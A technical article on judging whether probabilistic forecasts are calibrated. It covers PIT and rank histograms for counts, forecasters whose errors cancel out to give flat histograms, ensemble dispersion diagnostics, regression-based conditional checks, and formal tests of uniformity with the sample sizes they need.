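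Tesso and Vehtari measured the effect on simulated data from 50 groups, using models close to the true process. They generated 5,000 datasets for each of six combinations of model complexity and group size. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test should have rejected 5% of the fits but rejected at most 0.2%. Their own test, which allows for dependence, rejected between 4.7% and 5.2%. It combines a separate p-value for each PIT value, and these p-values are small only when the PIT value is near 0 or 1. In another experiment, the test had almost no power when the real data had thinner tails than the model, so it is poorly suited to finding humps.

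Weather forecasters can also use data twice without noticing. They often treat an analysis, a weather centre's own best estimate of the state of the atmosphere, as the truth. ECMWF placed its starting ensemble symmetrically around this analysis, so the "true" value was always inside the ensemble at the start of the forecast. Saetra and colleagues suggest that this distorted the rank histograms for up to about a day.

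### Counts

Counts, such as daily hospital admissions, are whole numbers, so their predictive distribution functions rise in steps. The PIT value of an observed count y is P(y), the forecast probability of a count of at most y, so it can only take the values at the tops of the steps. For a Poisson forecast with mean 2, these are 0.135, 0.406, 0.677, 0.857, 0.947 and so on. In a ten-bar histogram, a correct forecast leaves five bars empty, including the lowest, and puts 27% of the cases in each of two others. The average PIT value is 0.60, which makes the forecasts look too low. *Empirical Validation of a New Data Product from the Interstellar Boundary Explorer* (2023), on satellite data, illustrates the problem with 100,000 draws from a Poisson distribution with mean 2.

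For a count, the remedy from the first section gives the randomised PIT value

P(y − 1) + v × [P(y) − P(y − 1)],

where v is a random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and P(−1) is zero. A count of 1 under the Poisson forecast gets a value somewhere between 0.135 and 0.406. If the forecast is right, a count of 1 occurs with probability 0.271, which is also the length of this interval. The density there is therefore 1, and the same holds for every other count. The formula has to start from P(y − 1). Starting from P(y) would shift every value upwards and put some of them above 1.

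The disadvantage is that v adds noise. Two people with the same forecasts and outcomes will get different histograms, and with a few dozen cases the differences can be large. Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009), in *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data*, proposed a version without random numbers. Instead of putting each case at a random point in its interval, it spreads the case evenly over the whole interval. For an observed count y, the share of the case at or below u is

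- 0 if u is at most P(y − 1),
- (u − P(y − 1)) / (P(y) − P(y − 1)) if u is between P(y − 1) and P(y),
- 1 if u is at least P(y).

The analyst averages these shares over all cases. The height of each bar is the increase in the average from the bar's left edge to its right edge. With ten bars, a count of 1 under the Poisson forecast adds 24% of a case to the bar from 0.1 to 0.2, 37% to each of the next two, and 2% to the bar from 0.4 to 0.5. Paul and Meyer provide code for this histogram in the R package *surveillance*. The user's distribution function must return 0 at −1, or the calculation fails for counts of zero.

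The result is the same as averaging infinitely many randomised histograms. *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* (2017) shows that tests based on the non-randomised version have more power because they contain no added noise. But each case no longer has a single PIT value, so an analyst who wants to convert PIT values to normal scores still needs the randomised version.

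Coverage is also harder to interpret for counts. The Poisson forecast has a 5% quantile of 0 and a 95% quantile of 5, so its central 90% interval runs from 0 to 5. This interval contains 98.3% of the outcomes even though the forecast is exactly right. No interval starting at 0 has exactly 90% coverage, since 0 to 3 covers 85.7% and 0 to 4 covers 94.7%. Someone who only counted misses would conclude that the forecast was too wide, but the non-randomised histogram would be flat apart from chance variation.

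## Flat histograms from forecasts with wrong intervals

A PIT histogram combines all the cases, so a flat one shows only that the intervals have the right coverage on average. Suppose a temperature forecaster's intervals are too narrow in spring and too wide in autumn. The spring PIT values form a U and the autumn values form a hump, and together they can produce an almost level histogram even though the intervals are the wrong width every day.

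Let x stand for everything known when the forecaster issues the forecast, and let r(u; x) be the probability, given x, that the PIT value is at or below u. If the forecast is right in situation x, then r(u; x) = u for every u, by the proof in the first section. The histogram shows only the average of r(u; x) over the situations that occurred. This average equals u when every forecast is right, but also when errors in different situations cancel.

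A flat histogram still guarantees the right coverage at every level over all the cases together. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that the curve of observed coverage against nominal level is the cumulative distribution of the folded PIT values, |2u − 1|.

### Four forecasters with flat histograms

The first section used two of the four forecasters in a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues. On each of 10,000 days, the simulation draws a number μ from a standard normal distribution to represent the current state of the weather. It then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1.

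- The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues the correct distribution.
- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and issues the long-run distribution of outcomes every day, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2.
- The unfocused forecaster knows μ but tosses a coin, and issues an equal mixture of the correct distribution and a copy of it moved one unit up or down.
- Hamill's forecaster also knows μ but makes one of three errors at random each day. The centre is half a unit too high, or half a unit too low, or the centre is right and the variance is 1.69 instead of 1.

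| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Width of 90% intervals | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |

All four histograms look flat, but the forecasters have different continuous ranked probability scores (last column). This score is a penalty that depends on both calibration and sharpness.

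The climatological forecaster's intervals have the right coverage on average but don't reflect each day's μ. The 90% interval runs from −2.33 to 2.33 every day. It contains the outcome 98% of the time when μ is 0 but only 63% when μ is 2. Someone who sees only the forecast can't tell these days apart, so for that person 90% is the right probability. The forecaster can improve these forecasts only by finding out μ, because no other fixed distribution would be right.

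The unfocused forecaster has the relevant information and misuses it. On days when the copy is one unit too high, let the forecast's p quantile be at μ + x. On the other days the whole forecast is one unit lower, so its p quantile is at μ + x − 1. The outcome falls below the quantile with probability Φ(x) on the first kind of day and Φ(x − 1) on the other. The average of the two is

½ × [Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)] = p,

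because this is also how the mixture defines its p quantile. The histogram is therefore exactly flat. The central intervals even have the right coverage on each kind of day, but they are off-centre. When the copy is too high, 9% of the outcomes fall below the 90% interval and 1% above it.

Even when every forecast is centred correctly, a histogram can be flat because intervals are too narrow on some days and too wide on others. Gneiting and colleagues give a general construction, illustrated here with convenient numbers. Suppose the outcome has a standard deviation of 1 on volatile days and 0.2 on calm days, and that half the days are of each kind. On volatile days the forecaster issues an equal mixture of two correctly centred normal distributions with standard deviations 1 and 0.4. On calm days the forecast has the same shape at half the scale. The argument for the unfocused forecaster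 applies again, with halving in place of shifting, so the histogram is exactly flat. Yet the 90% intervals contain the outcome 80% of the time on volatile days and 99.9% of the time on calm days.

Gneiting and colleagues recommend choosing the forecaster with the sharpest distributions among those that are calibrated. If a flat histogram were the only test of calibration, someone following that rule here would choose the forecasts with wrong intervals, because their average variance is 0.36, compared with 0.52 for the correct forecasts.

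### Hamill's forecaster in detail

Hamill introduced this forecaster in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* to show that a histogram can look flat although every single forecast is wrong. Gneiting and colleagues describe a master forecaster who hands each day's task to one of three students. Write q for the standard normal quantile of p. If the student's centre is half a unit too high, the p quantile of the forecast is at μ + ½ + q, and the outcome falls below it with probability Φ(q + ½). For the student who is too low, the probability is Φ(q − ½). The student with variance 1.69 states a standard deviation of 1.3, which gives Φ(1.3q). The share of PIT values at or below p is the average,

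⅓ × [Φ(q + ½) + Φ(q − ½) + Φ(1.3q)].

| Student | PIT values in lowest tenth | PIT values in highest tenth | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a unit too high | 21.7% | 3.7% | 86% |
| Half a unit too low | 3.7% | 21.7% | 86% |
| Variance 1.69 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 97% |
| All three together | 10.1% | 10.1% | 89% |

The two biased students together produce a shallow U, as conditional biases do, and the third student's hump offsets it. The share of PIT values at or below p never differs from p by more than 0.0032. In a ten-bar histogram, each bar holds between 9.7% and 10.2% of the values. With 10,000 cases, chance alone moves each bar by about 0.3 percentage points, so the pattern is hard to see even in a sample that large.

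The z-scores don't help either. Their mean square is 1.25 for each of the biased students and 0.59 for the third, which averages to 1.03. The standard deviation of all the z-scores is about 1.02, so using it as a widening factor would barely change the intervals.

### Ensembles that vary too much or too little over time

Hamill's forecaster is artificial, but errors can also cancel in a weather centre's ensemble. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, studied a common fault in which the members vary too much or too little from one date to another. This is different from the spread between members on a single date. A member's variance over a whole season, called its climatological variance, should match that of the real temperature.

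The rank histogram is flat if the members are exchangeable with the truth. For means, variances and covariances, Dirkson and Buehner reduce exchangeability to three conditions:

1. The members and the truth have the same climatological mean.
2. They have the same climatological variance.
3. The covariance between two members is the same as the covariance between a member and the truth.

If the numbers are jointly normal, these conditions guarantee exchangeability. But a flat histogram requires less, because ranks depend only on the differences between the numbers. Let the members have variance V and covariance C with one another, and let the truth have variance W and covariance D with each member. The difference between two members has variance 2V − 2C, and the difference between a member and the truth has variance V + W − 2D. If the means match, the ranks of jointly normal numbers are uniform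 as soon as these two variances are equal, which happens when

V − W = 2(C − D).

In words, the error in the climatological variance must be twice the error in the covariance, but both errors can be large. Dirkson and Buehner derived the same condition for another standard check, which compares the ensemble's average variance with the mean squared error of its mean. They then showed by simulation that the rank histogram is also flat under this condition.

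Each of their experiments used 100,000 forecasts with 50 members.

| | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Climatological variance of a member | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Climatological variance of the truth | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Covariance between two members | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Covariance between a member and the truth | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Variance of the difference between two members | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Variance of the difference between a member and the truth | 1.4 | 0.2 |

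Both rank histograms were flat apart from small random variations. But when the ensemble forecast unusual weather, the truth was usually among the members closest to normal in Experiment 2 and among the most extreme members in Experiment 3.

The covariances imply that in Experiment 2 the truth averages about 0.54 times the ensemble mean and varies around that value with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The members have a standard deviation of 0.84 around their own mean, so their intervals are much too wide and centered in the wrong place. When the ensemble mean is 2, the 90% interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.4, while the truth is close to 1.1. The interval almost always contains the truth when the ensemble mean is within 2.5 of normal, and almost never when it is more than 3.5 away. Coverage averages 90% overall, but the intervals are far too wide in ordinary weather and fail in extreme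 weather, when people most need them. In Experiment 3, the 90% intervals contain the truth less than half the time when the ensemble mean is two of its standard deviations from normal.

A reliability diagram, which plots how often an event occurred against its forecast probability, revealed both faults. The forecasts in Experiment 2 greatly overstated the probability of exceeding the 95th percentile of the true values, and those in Experiment 3 understated it. A constant bias is easier to detect. In Experiment 1, a bias offset the ensemble's excess variance, so its variance matched its mean squared error, but the rank histogram was sloped and humped.

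Dirkson and Buehner found the same kind of cancellation in the Canadian weather service's 20-member operational ensemble. They examined five-day forecasts of temperature at the 925 hPa pressure level, less than a kilometre above sea level, between 12 July and 12 September, and treated the service's own analysis of the weather as the truth. Over the southeastern United States, the members' climatological variance was mostly well above that of the analysis, but twice the covariance error was about as large as the excess. The rank histogram was sloped because the forecasts were too warm on average. After Dirkson and Buehner subtracted the average bias at each grid point, the histogram was approximately flat, yet the ensemble still forecast extreme heat too often.

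This example covers one region in one summer, so it shows that the cancellation can happen in practice but not how common it is. But variance and covariance errors generally had the same sign across the map, so at least partial cancellation is likely elsewhere.

### Whether "underdispersion" is ill-defined

Dirkson and Buehner conclude that "perfect dispersion" and "underdispersion" are ill-defined when forecasters infer them from rank histograms or by comparing spread with error. In their main example, which comes from two 2011 papers, the members have a climatological variance of 4 instead of 1, and the correlation is 0.9 both between members and between a member and the truth. The variance within the ensemble is then 0.4, but the variance of the truth around the ensemble mean is 1, so the error ratio s is 1.58 and the histogram is U-shaped.

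The right correction is to halve every member's distance from the climatological mean. This satisfies all three conditions and reduces the variance within the ensemble from 0.4 to 0.1, so the correct intervals are half as wide as the original ones, even though the original histogram was U-shaped. The usual response to a U-shaped histogram would be to increase the spread. Adding independent noise with variance 0.6 to each member does flatten the histogram, but it raises the climatological variance, already four times too large, to 4.6 and makes the intervals more than three times as wide as necessary.

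The example is sound, but "underdispersed" is still an accurate description of these forecasts. The original 95% intervals contain the truth only about 78% of the time, so they are too narrow for the errors around those ensemble means. Pooled coverage has a clear definition, and the U-shaped histogram reflects it correctly. As with a seasonal bias, though, neither the histogram nor the term shows whether the forecaster should widen the intervals or move their centres. Here, moving the centres reduces the standard deviation of the errors from 1 to 0.32, and the original spread of 0.63 is then too large.

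The label "too wide" is safer than "too narrow". Dirkson and Buehner found that when the spread exceeded the error, the spread always had to be reduced. This makes sense because correcting the forecasts' centres can only reduce the errors further.

They propose reporting three numbers for each place and forecast range instead: the difference in climatological mean, the difference in climatological variance, and the correlation between members minus the correlation between members and truth. These would reveal the errors in all their experiments. But they can miss errors that cancel out, because an ensemble that is too wide on some days and too narrow on others can still have the right variances and correlations overall.

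### Separate histograms and average distributions

The simplest way to find cancelling errors is to draw separate histograms for groups of cases, as with the seasonal bias in the previous section. Several researchers have proposed this for ensembles, including Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz (2012) in *Rank histograms of stratified Monte-Carlo ensembles*. The groups can be based on season, place, forecast range or stated uncertainty.

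Grouping the forecasts by stated uncertainty shows that the intervals from Hamill's forecaster are wrong, without requiring any knowledge of μ or the students. When the stated standard deviation is 1, 12.7% of the PIT values fall in each outer tenth and the 90% intervals have 86% coverage. When it is 1.3, the figures are 4.8% and 97%. The two biases still cancel in the first group. Grouping by the forecast's centre helps separate them, because forecasts that are too high have higher centres. When the stated standard deviation is 1 and the centre is 2, the forecast is too high 88% of the time.

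The same method has revealed cancelling errors in AI forecasting models. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 general-purpose models on 55 datasets. One model, Moirai-Small, appeared well calibrated on hourly pollution data when all its forecasts were taken together. But when it predicted pollution peaks, 27% of the outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. When it predicted low values, the errors had the opposite sign. Across models and datasets, forecasts tended to be too extreme in both directions, as in Dirkson and Buehner's Experiment 2.

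The study measured miscalibration as the average gap between each quantile's nominal level and the share of outcomes below it. For Moirai-Small, the average gap over all datasets was 5.3 percentage points with all forecasts pooled, 8.6 when calculated separately for each number of steps ahead, and 12.8 when predicted value was also taken into account. Chance variation makes the measured gap larger whenever forecasts are divided more finely, and it accounted for nearly half of the increase from 8.6 to 12.8.

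These errors also limit what recalibration can achieve. A single correction curve for PIT values moves the coverage of every forecast at a given nominal level in the same direction, so it can't widen the intervals for predicted peaks while narrowing the others. A standard recalibration method fitted to the earliest 20% of the forecasts reduced the pooled gap on later data by 37%, but it reduced the gap that takes the predicted value into account by only 15%.

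Separate histograms can miss errors unrelated to the chosen groups, and small groups produce ragged histograms. Grouping by the ensemble's own mean also biases the ranks. When that mean is high, the members are more likely to be too high by chance, so the truth tends to rank low even if the ensemble is perfect. With ten members and a correlation of 0.5, the truth averages 91% of the ensemble mean's distance from normal. To avoid this, the forecaster can define the groups with a few members and rank the truth among the rest.

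Gneiting and colleagues recommend comparing the average of all the forecast distributions with the overall distribution of outcomes. The average distribution has a variance of 2.40 for Hamill's forecaster and 2.5 for the unfocused forecaster, while the outcomes have a variance of 2. In Dirkson and Buehner's Experiment 2, the average distribution has a variance of 4 and the outcomes have a variance of 1, so the comparison would make the fault obvious.

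But this comparison uses only the two overall distributions and ignores which forecast belonged to which outcome. A forecaster who centres every forecast on −μ, like the earlier software with a sign error, passes this comparison but produces a deeply U-shaped PIT histogram. It is therefore best to use both checks, although a forecaster who passes both can still be wrong in individual cases.

### Regression of PIT values on the inputs

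Instead of choosing groups by hand, an analyst can estimate the function r(u; x) directly. Dey, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Conditionally Calibrated Predictive Distributions by Probability-Probability Map*, do this with a set of past cases that the forecasting model has not used:

1. Calculate the PIT value of each case.
2. For each case, draw several random thresholds u between 0 and 1, and record whether the PIT value is at or below each one.
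3. Fit a regression that predicts this yes-or-no result from u and the inputs x. Dey and colleagues mostly use a neural network whose output can't fall as u rises.

The fitted value estimates r(u; x). For a given x, its plot against u should follow the diagonal. If the curve lies above the diagonal throughout, the forecasts at that x are too high. If it lies above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, they are too narrow. To test the forecasts at one x, the analyst averages the curve's squared distance from the diagonal, then repeats the fit many times with uniform random numbers in place of the PIT values to see how large that average gets by chance.

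The same function can also correct the forecasts. If the original distribution function is F(y | x), the corrected one is r(F(y | x); x). Unlike a single correction curve, this can widen the intervals in one situation and narrow them in another.

Dey and colleagues applied the method to galaxy redshifts. Redshifts indicate distance, and astronomers often have to estimate them from a galaxy's brightness in a few colours. They started with trainZ, a deliberately bad method from *Evaluation of probabilistic photometric redshift estimation approaches* (2020). It gives every galaxy the same distribution, that of all the redshifts in the training data, so it is a climatological forecaster. Its pooled PIT values were close to uniform, but the estimates of r(u; x) for individual galaxies were far from the diagonal.

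After correction with about 44,000 galaxies, trainZ's score on a measure of error in the predicted densities improved from −0.83 to −10.71, where lower is better. The best other method in the comparison scored −10.60. Because trainZ ignores the inputs, its PIT values are the redshifts on another scale, so the regression had to learn the whole relation between colours and redshift. The improvement reflects how well it did so and is not evidence that trainZ was nearly right.

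The method also works for simulation-based calibration checks, with the simulated dataset as the input. A regression on the observation y would detect the error in the earlier program, which left out the prior but still produced a flat histogram.

The result depends on which inputs the analyst includes. Hamill's students take turns at random, regardless of the weather, so their errors cancel at every value of μ. A regression on μ alone would miss these errors, but adding the forecast's centre and width would reveal them. The method also needs enough data; in a simulated example with two inputs, it consistently reached 90% coverage only with about 2,000 cases or more. It can correct a forecast only if the original distribution covers every range in which outcomes can occur.

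*Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps* (2026) uses a more restrictive version, in which the PIT values at each input follow a family of curves with a few parameters. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, as *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) notes, no useful procedure can guarantee exact coverage at every input without further assumptions. When inputs vary continuously, an analyst hardly ever sees two identical inputs and has to assume that similar inputs produce similar errors.

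### The ordering of calibration concepts

In their 2026 review, Resin and colleagues arrange the different meanings of "calibrated" by strength. The strongest is auto-calibration, which requires that among all cases with the same forecast distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. The table below applies five of these concepts to the four forecasters.

| Concept | Requirement | Ideal | Climatological | Unfocused | Hamill's |
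|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-calibration | Outcomes follow the forecast among cases with the same forecast | yes | yes | no | no |
| Quantile calibration | Among cases with the same 10% quantile, 10% of outcomes fall below it, and likewise at other levels | yes | yes | no | no |
| Threshold calibration | Among cases with the same forecast probability of staying below a threshold, that share do | yes | yes | no | no |
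| Probabilistic calibration | PIT values are uniform over all cases | yes | yes | yes | almost |
| Marginal calibration | The average forecast matches the overall distribution of outcomes | yes | yes | no | no |

Auto-calibration implies all the other concepts in the table. For continuous forecasts, quantile calibration implies a flat PIT histogram, and threshold calibration implies marginal calibration. Neither of the two concepts at the bottom implies the other, and the review gives an example that satisfies both but none of the stronger ones.

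The stronger concepts are harder to check. Resin and colleagues consider auto-calibration very difficult, if not impossible, to check for real-valued outcomes. An analyst rarely has several cases with exactly the same predictive distribution. Quantile and threshold calibration are more practical to check because each check uses only one number from each forecast, but each level or threshold needs a separate plot. The analysis of Moirai-Small's pollution forecasts by predicted value checked quantile calibration, and Dirkson and Buehner's reliability diagrams checked threshold calibration.

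For events that either happen or don't, such as rain tomorrow, the forecast is a single probability, and most of the kinds of calibration in this ordering become equivalent. If the randomised PIT values are uniform, the forecasts are auto-calibrated.

The ordering does not include regression on the inputs, which uses information that the forecaster may have ignored. Resin and colleagues follow Dawid's principle and consider only the forecasts and the outcomes. The climatological forecaster therefore meets every requirement in the table, even though a regression of its PIT values on μ shows that its forecasts are too low on days when μ is high.

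## How far the plot can be read by eye, and what to use besides

Random variation in the bars can hide a real U or produce a false one. Collecting more cases reduces this variation relative to the bars' height, but it does not reveal errors that cancel. Suppose a statistician runs a simulation-based calibration check with 100 datasets and sorts the PIT values into ten bars. If the posterior is right, each bar holds 10 values on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. If the errors are 10% larger than stated (s = 1.1), each end bar holds 12.2 on average. The excess of 2.2 is less than one standard deviation, which is too small to see reliably.

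### The number of cases needed

Adding the two end bars together makes better use of the data. Correct forecasts put 20% of the PIT values in the two outer tenths, and forecasts with s = 1.1 put 24.4% there. With N cases, the standard error of this share is √(0.2 × 0.8/N), or 0.4/√N. The difference of 4.4 percentage points equals two standard errors when

N = (2 × 0.4 / 0.044)² ≈ 330.

The standard deviation of the z-scores needs fewer cases because it uses the size of every error, not just whether the error was large. For N normal z-scores, its standard error is about 1/√(2N), so two standard errors are about 0.1 when N is 200.

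| Error ratio s | Share in the two outer tenths | Cases needed, outer tenths | Cases needed, z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.9% | 80 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 15.4% | 310 | 200 |
| 1.05 | 22.2% | 1,290 | 800 |
| 1.1 | 24.4% | 330 | 200 |
| 1.2 | 28.6% | 90 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 39.3% | 17 | 8 |

These numbers are the minimum for a usable check, because when the expected signal is two standard errors, the observed signal falls below that level about half the time. To detect s = 1.1 in 80% of attempts, the statistician needs about 680 datasets when using the outer tenths, or about 420 when using the z-scores.

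Z-scores lose much of their advantage when the errors have fat tails, because a few extreme errors then dominate the variance. With Laplace errors, detecting s = 1.1 from the z-scores takes about 500 cases. The usual chi-squared test of a variance assumes normal data, so Pernot (2022), in *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry*, instead resamples the z-scores to see how much their variance changes. In one example, Pernot simulated 1,000 fat-tailed errors with correctly stated uncertainties, and the z-scores happened to have a variance of 0.894. The chi-squared test would have rejected these uncertainties, but the resampling interval ran from 0.8 to 1.0, so Pernot accepted them.

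Coverage counts need large samples too. According to Pernot, it takes at least 150 cases to distinguish 99% coverage from a nominal 95% with 80% probability. Checking groups of cases separately therefore takes a lot of data, and Pernot aims for about 150 cases in each group.

### Bands around single bars

Many plots include a band that shows how far a single bar should vary by chance. With 100 cases and ten bars, the 95% band from the binomial distribution runs from 5 to 16 cases per bar. If the forecasts are right, any one bar falls outside this band 4.4% of the time, but at least one of the ten falls outside about 36% of the time. Pernot's plots use the Poisson distribution, which gives a slightly wider band, from 4 to 17. Even with this band, at least one bar falls outside about 16% of the time when the forecasts are right.

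A band that allows for all ten bars must run from about 3 to 19. The end bars average 19.6 when s is 1.5, so this band would miss most errors smaller than that. It also doesn't account for the bars' positions, which matter because tall bars at both ends are the pattern that too-narrow intervals produce, while a single tall bar in the middle is probably chance.

### The number of bars

Heinrich tested how people judge these plots. Statisticians at the Norwegian Computing Center in Oslo looked at printed histograms with 5, 6, 8 or 10 bars and marked each one as coming from uniform data or not. More than 15 people took part, and they labelled 432 histograms.

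A simple rule reproduced four out of five of their decisions. It rejects the histogram if the average of (h − 1)² over the bars is above 0.1, where h is the height of a bar, scaled so that a flat histogram has a height of 1 everywhere. This average times the number of cases, N, is the ordinary chi-squared statistic, so the rule rejects when chi-squared exceeds N/10.

Heinrich calculates that with 100 cases, someone following this rule would reject correct forecasts about 5% of the time with five bars, 10% with six and 33% with nine. With 50 cases, the number of bars must fall to two, three and five to keep the same error rates. With ten bars, they would reject more than 80% of correct forecasts.

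In large samples the same rule is too lenient. Once chance variation is negligible, the average squared deviation of ten bars exceeds 0.1 only if s is above about 1.3. When s is 1.3, the 95% intervals contain the true value only 87% of the time.

Heinrich made the histograms by raising and lowering bars at random, without any underlying data, so there were no right answers. The study therefore shows how much unevenness people tolerate, but not how well they recognise a U shape. Tolerance varied, and thresholds of 0.05 and 0.2 fitted the decisions only slightly worse than 0.1.

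Heinrich recommends about ten bars at most, and five or fewer when there are fewer than 100 cases. Three bars are enough to show a slope, a U or a hump, but with only two, a symmetric U looks flat. This advice suits small samples, but the earlier fat-tailed example needed 20 bars to show its wings, so a forecaster with thousands of cases should use more.

For rank histograms, it helps to choose the number of draws with the bars in mind. The example in Stan's *testing uniformity* uses 999 draws, which give 1,000 possible ranks, so each of 20 bars covers exactly 50 of them. (The guide's last line of arithmetic puts the highest rank in bar 50, but its formula gives bar 20.)

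### Cumulative plots with simultaneous bands

A cumulative plot can be safer than a histogram because it doesn't require choosing a number of bars. For each u between 0 and 1, it shows the share of PIT values at or below u, which should be close to u. Differences between the share and u are small compared with the height of the plot, so *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit* recommends plotting the share minus u. In the paper's example, a histogram of one set of 250 random values stayed within its bands with 20 bars but not with 50, while the cumulative curve stayed within its band.

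The shapes take some getting used to, because a U in the difference plot has nothing to do with narrow intervals.

| Fault | PIT histogram | Difference plot |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals too narrow | U | above zero on the left, below zero on the right |
| Intervals too wide | hump | below zero on the left, above zero on the right |
| Forecasts too low | slopes up to the right | a U below zero |
| Forecasts too high | slopes down to the right | an arch above zero |

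In one of the paper's examples, the outcomes were a quarter of a standard deviation higher than forecast. The slope was only somewhat visible in a histogram of 250 values with 50 bars, but the difference plot had a clear U shape.

The band has to contain the whole curve, not just one point on it. At any given u, the number of PIT values at or below u follows a binomial distribution with N trials and probability u. If the band covered 95% of this distribution at every point, a correct curve would still leave it somewhere far more than 5% of the time. The paper widens the band by simulation:

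1. Generate many samples of N uniform values.
2. Follow each sample's cumulative curve and record how extreme it gets, as the smallest two-sided binomial tail probability at any point.
3. Find the value γ that 5% of these smallest probabilities fall below.
4. At each u, draw the band between the γ/2 and 1 − γ/2 quantiles of the binomial distribution.

A correct forecast then leaves the band about 5% of the time. For 250 values, the simulation took ten seconds on a 2015 laptop. A second method, which directly calculates the probability of staying inside the band, took 0.6 seconds.

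With samples of 100 values, the band detected most kinds of departure about as well as the best specialised tests. It did worse when the values clustered in the middle, as they do when intervals are too wide. The band also can't remove sampling noise. At s = 1.1, the curve departs from zero by at most 0.023, while its standard error there is 0.035 with 100 cases.

The paper also applies the plot to SBC for the eight-schools model. For each of 500 simulated datasets, it ranks the true spread between schools among 150 nearly independent posterior draws. High ranks were much too rare, so the curve left the band. The sampling algorithm had failed to reach the region of the posterior where the spread is small, so its draws were too high.

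### Formal tests of uniformity

A test reduces the plot to one number, and different tests detect different faults. Wu and Griffin use several together to evaluate their forecasts.

| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | Differences between the bars and their expected heights | The order of the bars |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | The largest gap between the cumulative curve and the diagonal | Errors near 0 and 1 |
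| Anderson–Darling | All the gaps, with more weight near 0 and 1 | Dependence between cases |
| Doornik–Hansen | Skewness and kurtosis of the normal scores | Bias and wrong width |
| Ljung–Box | Correlation of PIT values over time | Any error that leaves the values independent |
| Berkowitz | Mean, variance and first-order dependence of the normal scores | Fat tails |

The Doornik–Hansen test can detect a wrong shape that leaves the histogram roughly flat. But it uses skewness and kurtosis, which don't depend on scale, so a normal forecast with intervals half as wide as they should be would pass.

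The chi-squared statistic adds up (count − expected)²/expected over the bars, so shuffling the bars of a perfect U would not change it. To address this, Jolliffe and Primo proposed in 2008 to separate the parts of the statistic due to a slope and to a U or hump. R Documentation's *TestRankhist {SpecsVerification}* describes software that does this.

For ten bars, the calculation starts by dividing each bar's excess over its expected count by the square root of the expected count. To measure the U, the software multiplies these ten numbers by weights proportional to

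6, 2, −1, −3, −4, −4, −3, −1, 2, 6,

scaled so that their squares add up to 1, then adds the products and squares the sum. The weights for the slope rise evenly from −9 to 9, with the same scaling. If the forecasts are right, each result follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 about one time in twenty. The sum before squaring is positive for a U and negative for a hump.

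This test is much more sensitive to a mild U than the full chi-squared test. At s = 1.1, the U component accounts for about 90% of the systematic departure from a flat histogram but uses only one of the nine degrees of freedom. With 700 cases, this test would detect the fault about 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for the full test.

More bars can also make the chi-squared test worse, because most of the additional bars contribute noise and hardly any signal. Heinrich advises applying the test to the individual ranks because grouping them discards information, but with 99 draws, and so 100 possible ranks, this would detect s = 1.1 in 700 cases only about a quarter of the time.

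The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a poor choice for detecting wrong widths. The cumulative curve has to start at 0 and end at 1, so it stays close to the diagonal near both ends, where narrow intervals change the bars most. At s = 1.1, the largest gap between the curve and the diagonal is 0.023. The test's 5% threshold, about 1.36/√N, doesn't fall to that level until there are about 3,500 cases.

### Folded PIT values and the effect of bias

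Folding the PIT values to |2u − 1| makes the test more sensitive to width because it combines the two ends of the histogram. The cumulative curve of the folded values is the coverage curve (see the section on flat histograms). At s = 1.1, the largest gap between this curve and the diagonal is 0.046, twice the gap for the unfolded values. The test's threshold falls to the size of the gap at about 870 cases, compared with 3,500 for the unfolded values.

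*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* draws a band around the diagonal with half-width

√(ln(2/α) / (2N)),

where α is the acceptable rate of false alarms. At α = 5% the half-width is 0.136 for 100 cases and 0.071 for 365, a year of daily forecasts. The forecasts fail if the coverage curve leaves the band at any level.

The paper compares this with testing the coverage at several levels separately and applying a Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. That correction is too conservative because neighbouring levels share almost all their cases. A single band avoids this problem, but it is equally wide at every level, even though coverage near 95% varies much less by chance than coverage near 50%. With 100 cases, 95% intervals could contain the true value only 82% of the time and still pass, whereas ten separate tests with the correction would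 require at least 88%. The bands from *Graphical Test* avoid this weakness by narrowing towards the ends.

For safety-critical systems, such as a robot near a cliff, intervals that are too wide may be acceptable. *Recipes* therefore also includes a one-sided test that rejects the forecasts only if coverage is too low. The test's thresholds are 0.122 for 100 cases and 0.064 for 365.

The paper describes this test as "effectively blind to bias", because bias supposedly doesn't push folded values towards 1. That is wrong. If the stated standard deviation is right but every forecast is one standard deviation too high, the coverage of the 95% intervals is

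Φ(1.96 − 1) − Φ(−1.96 − 1) = 0.83.

Misses, the cases with folded values above 0.95, have become more than three times as common. The coverage curve's largest shortfall is 0.207, at a nominal level of about 72%. With 100 cases, the one-sided test would reject these forecasts more than 95% of the time.

The test is less sensitive to small biases. A bias of half a standard deviation produces a shortfall of 0.058, which is below the threshold even with 365 cases. When the bias is small, the shortfall grows with its square, so halving the bias reduces the shortfall to about a quarter.

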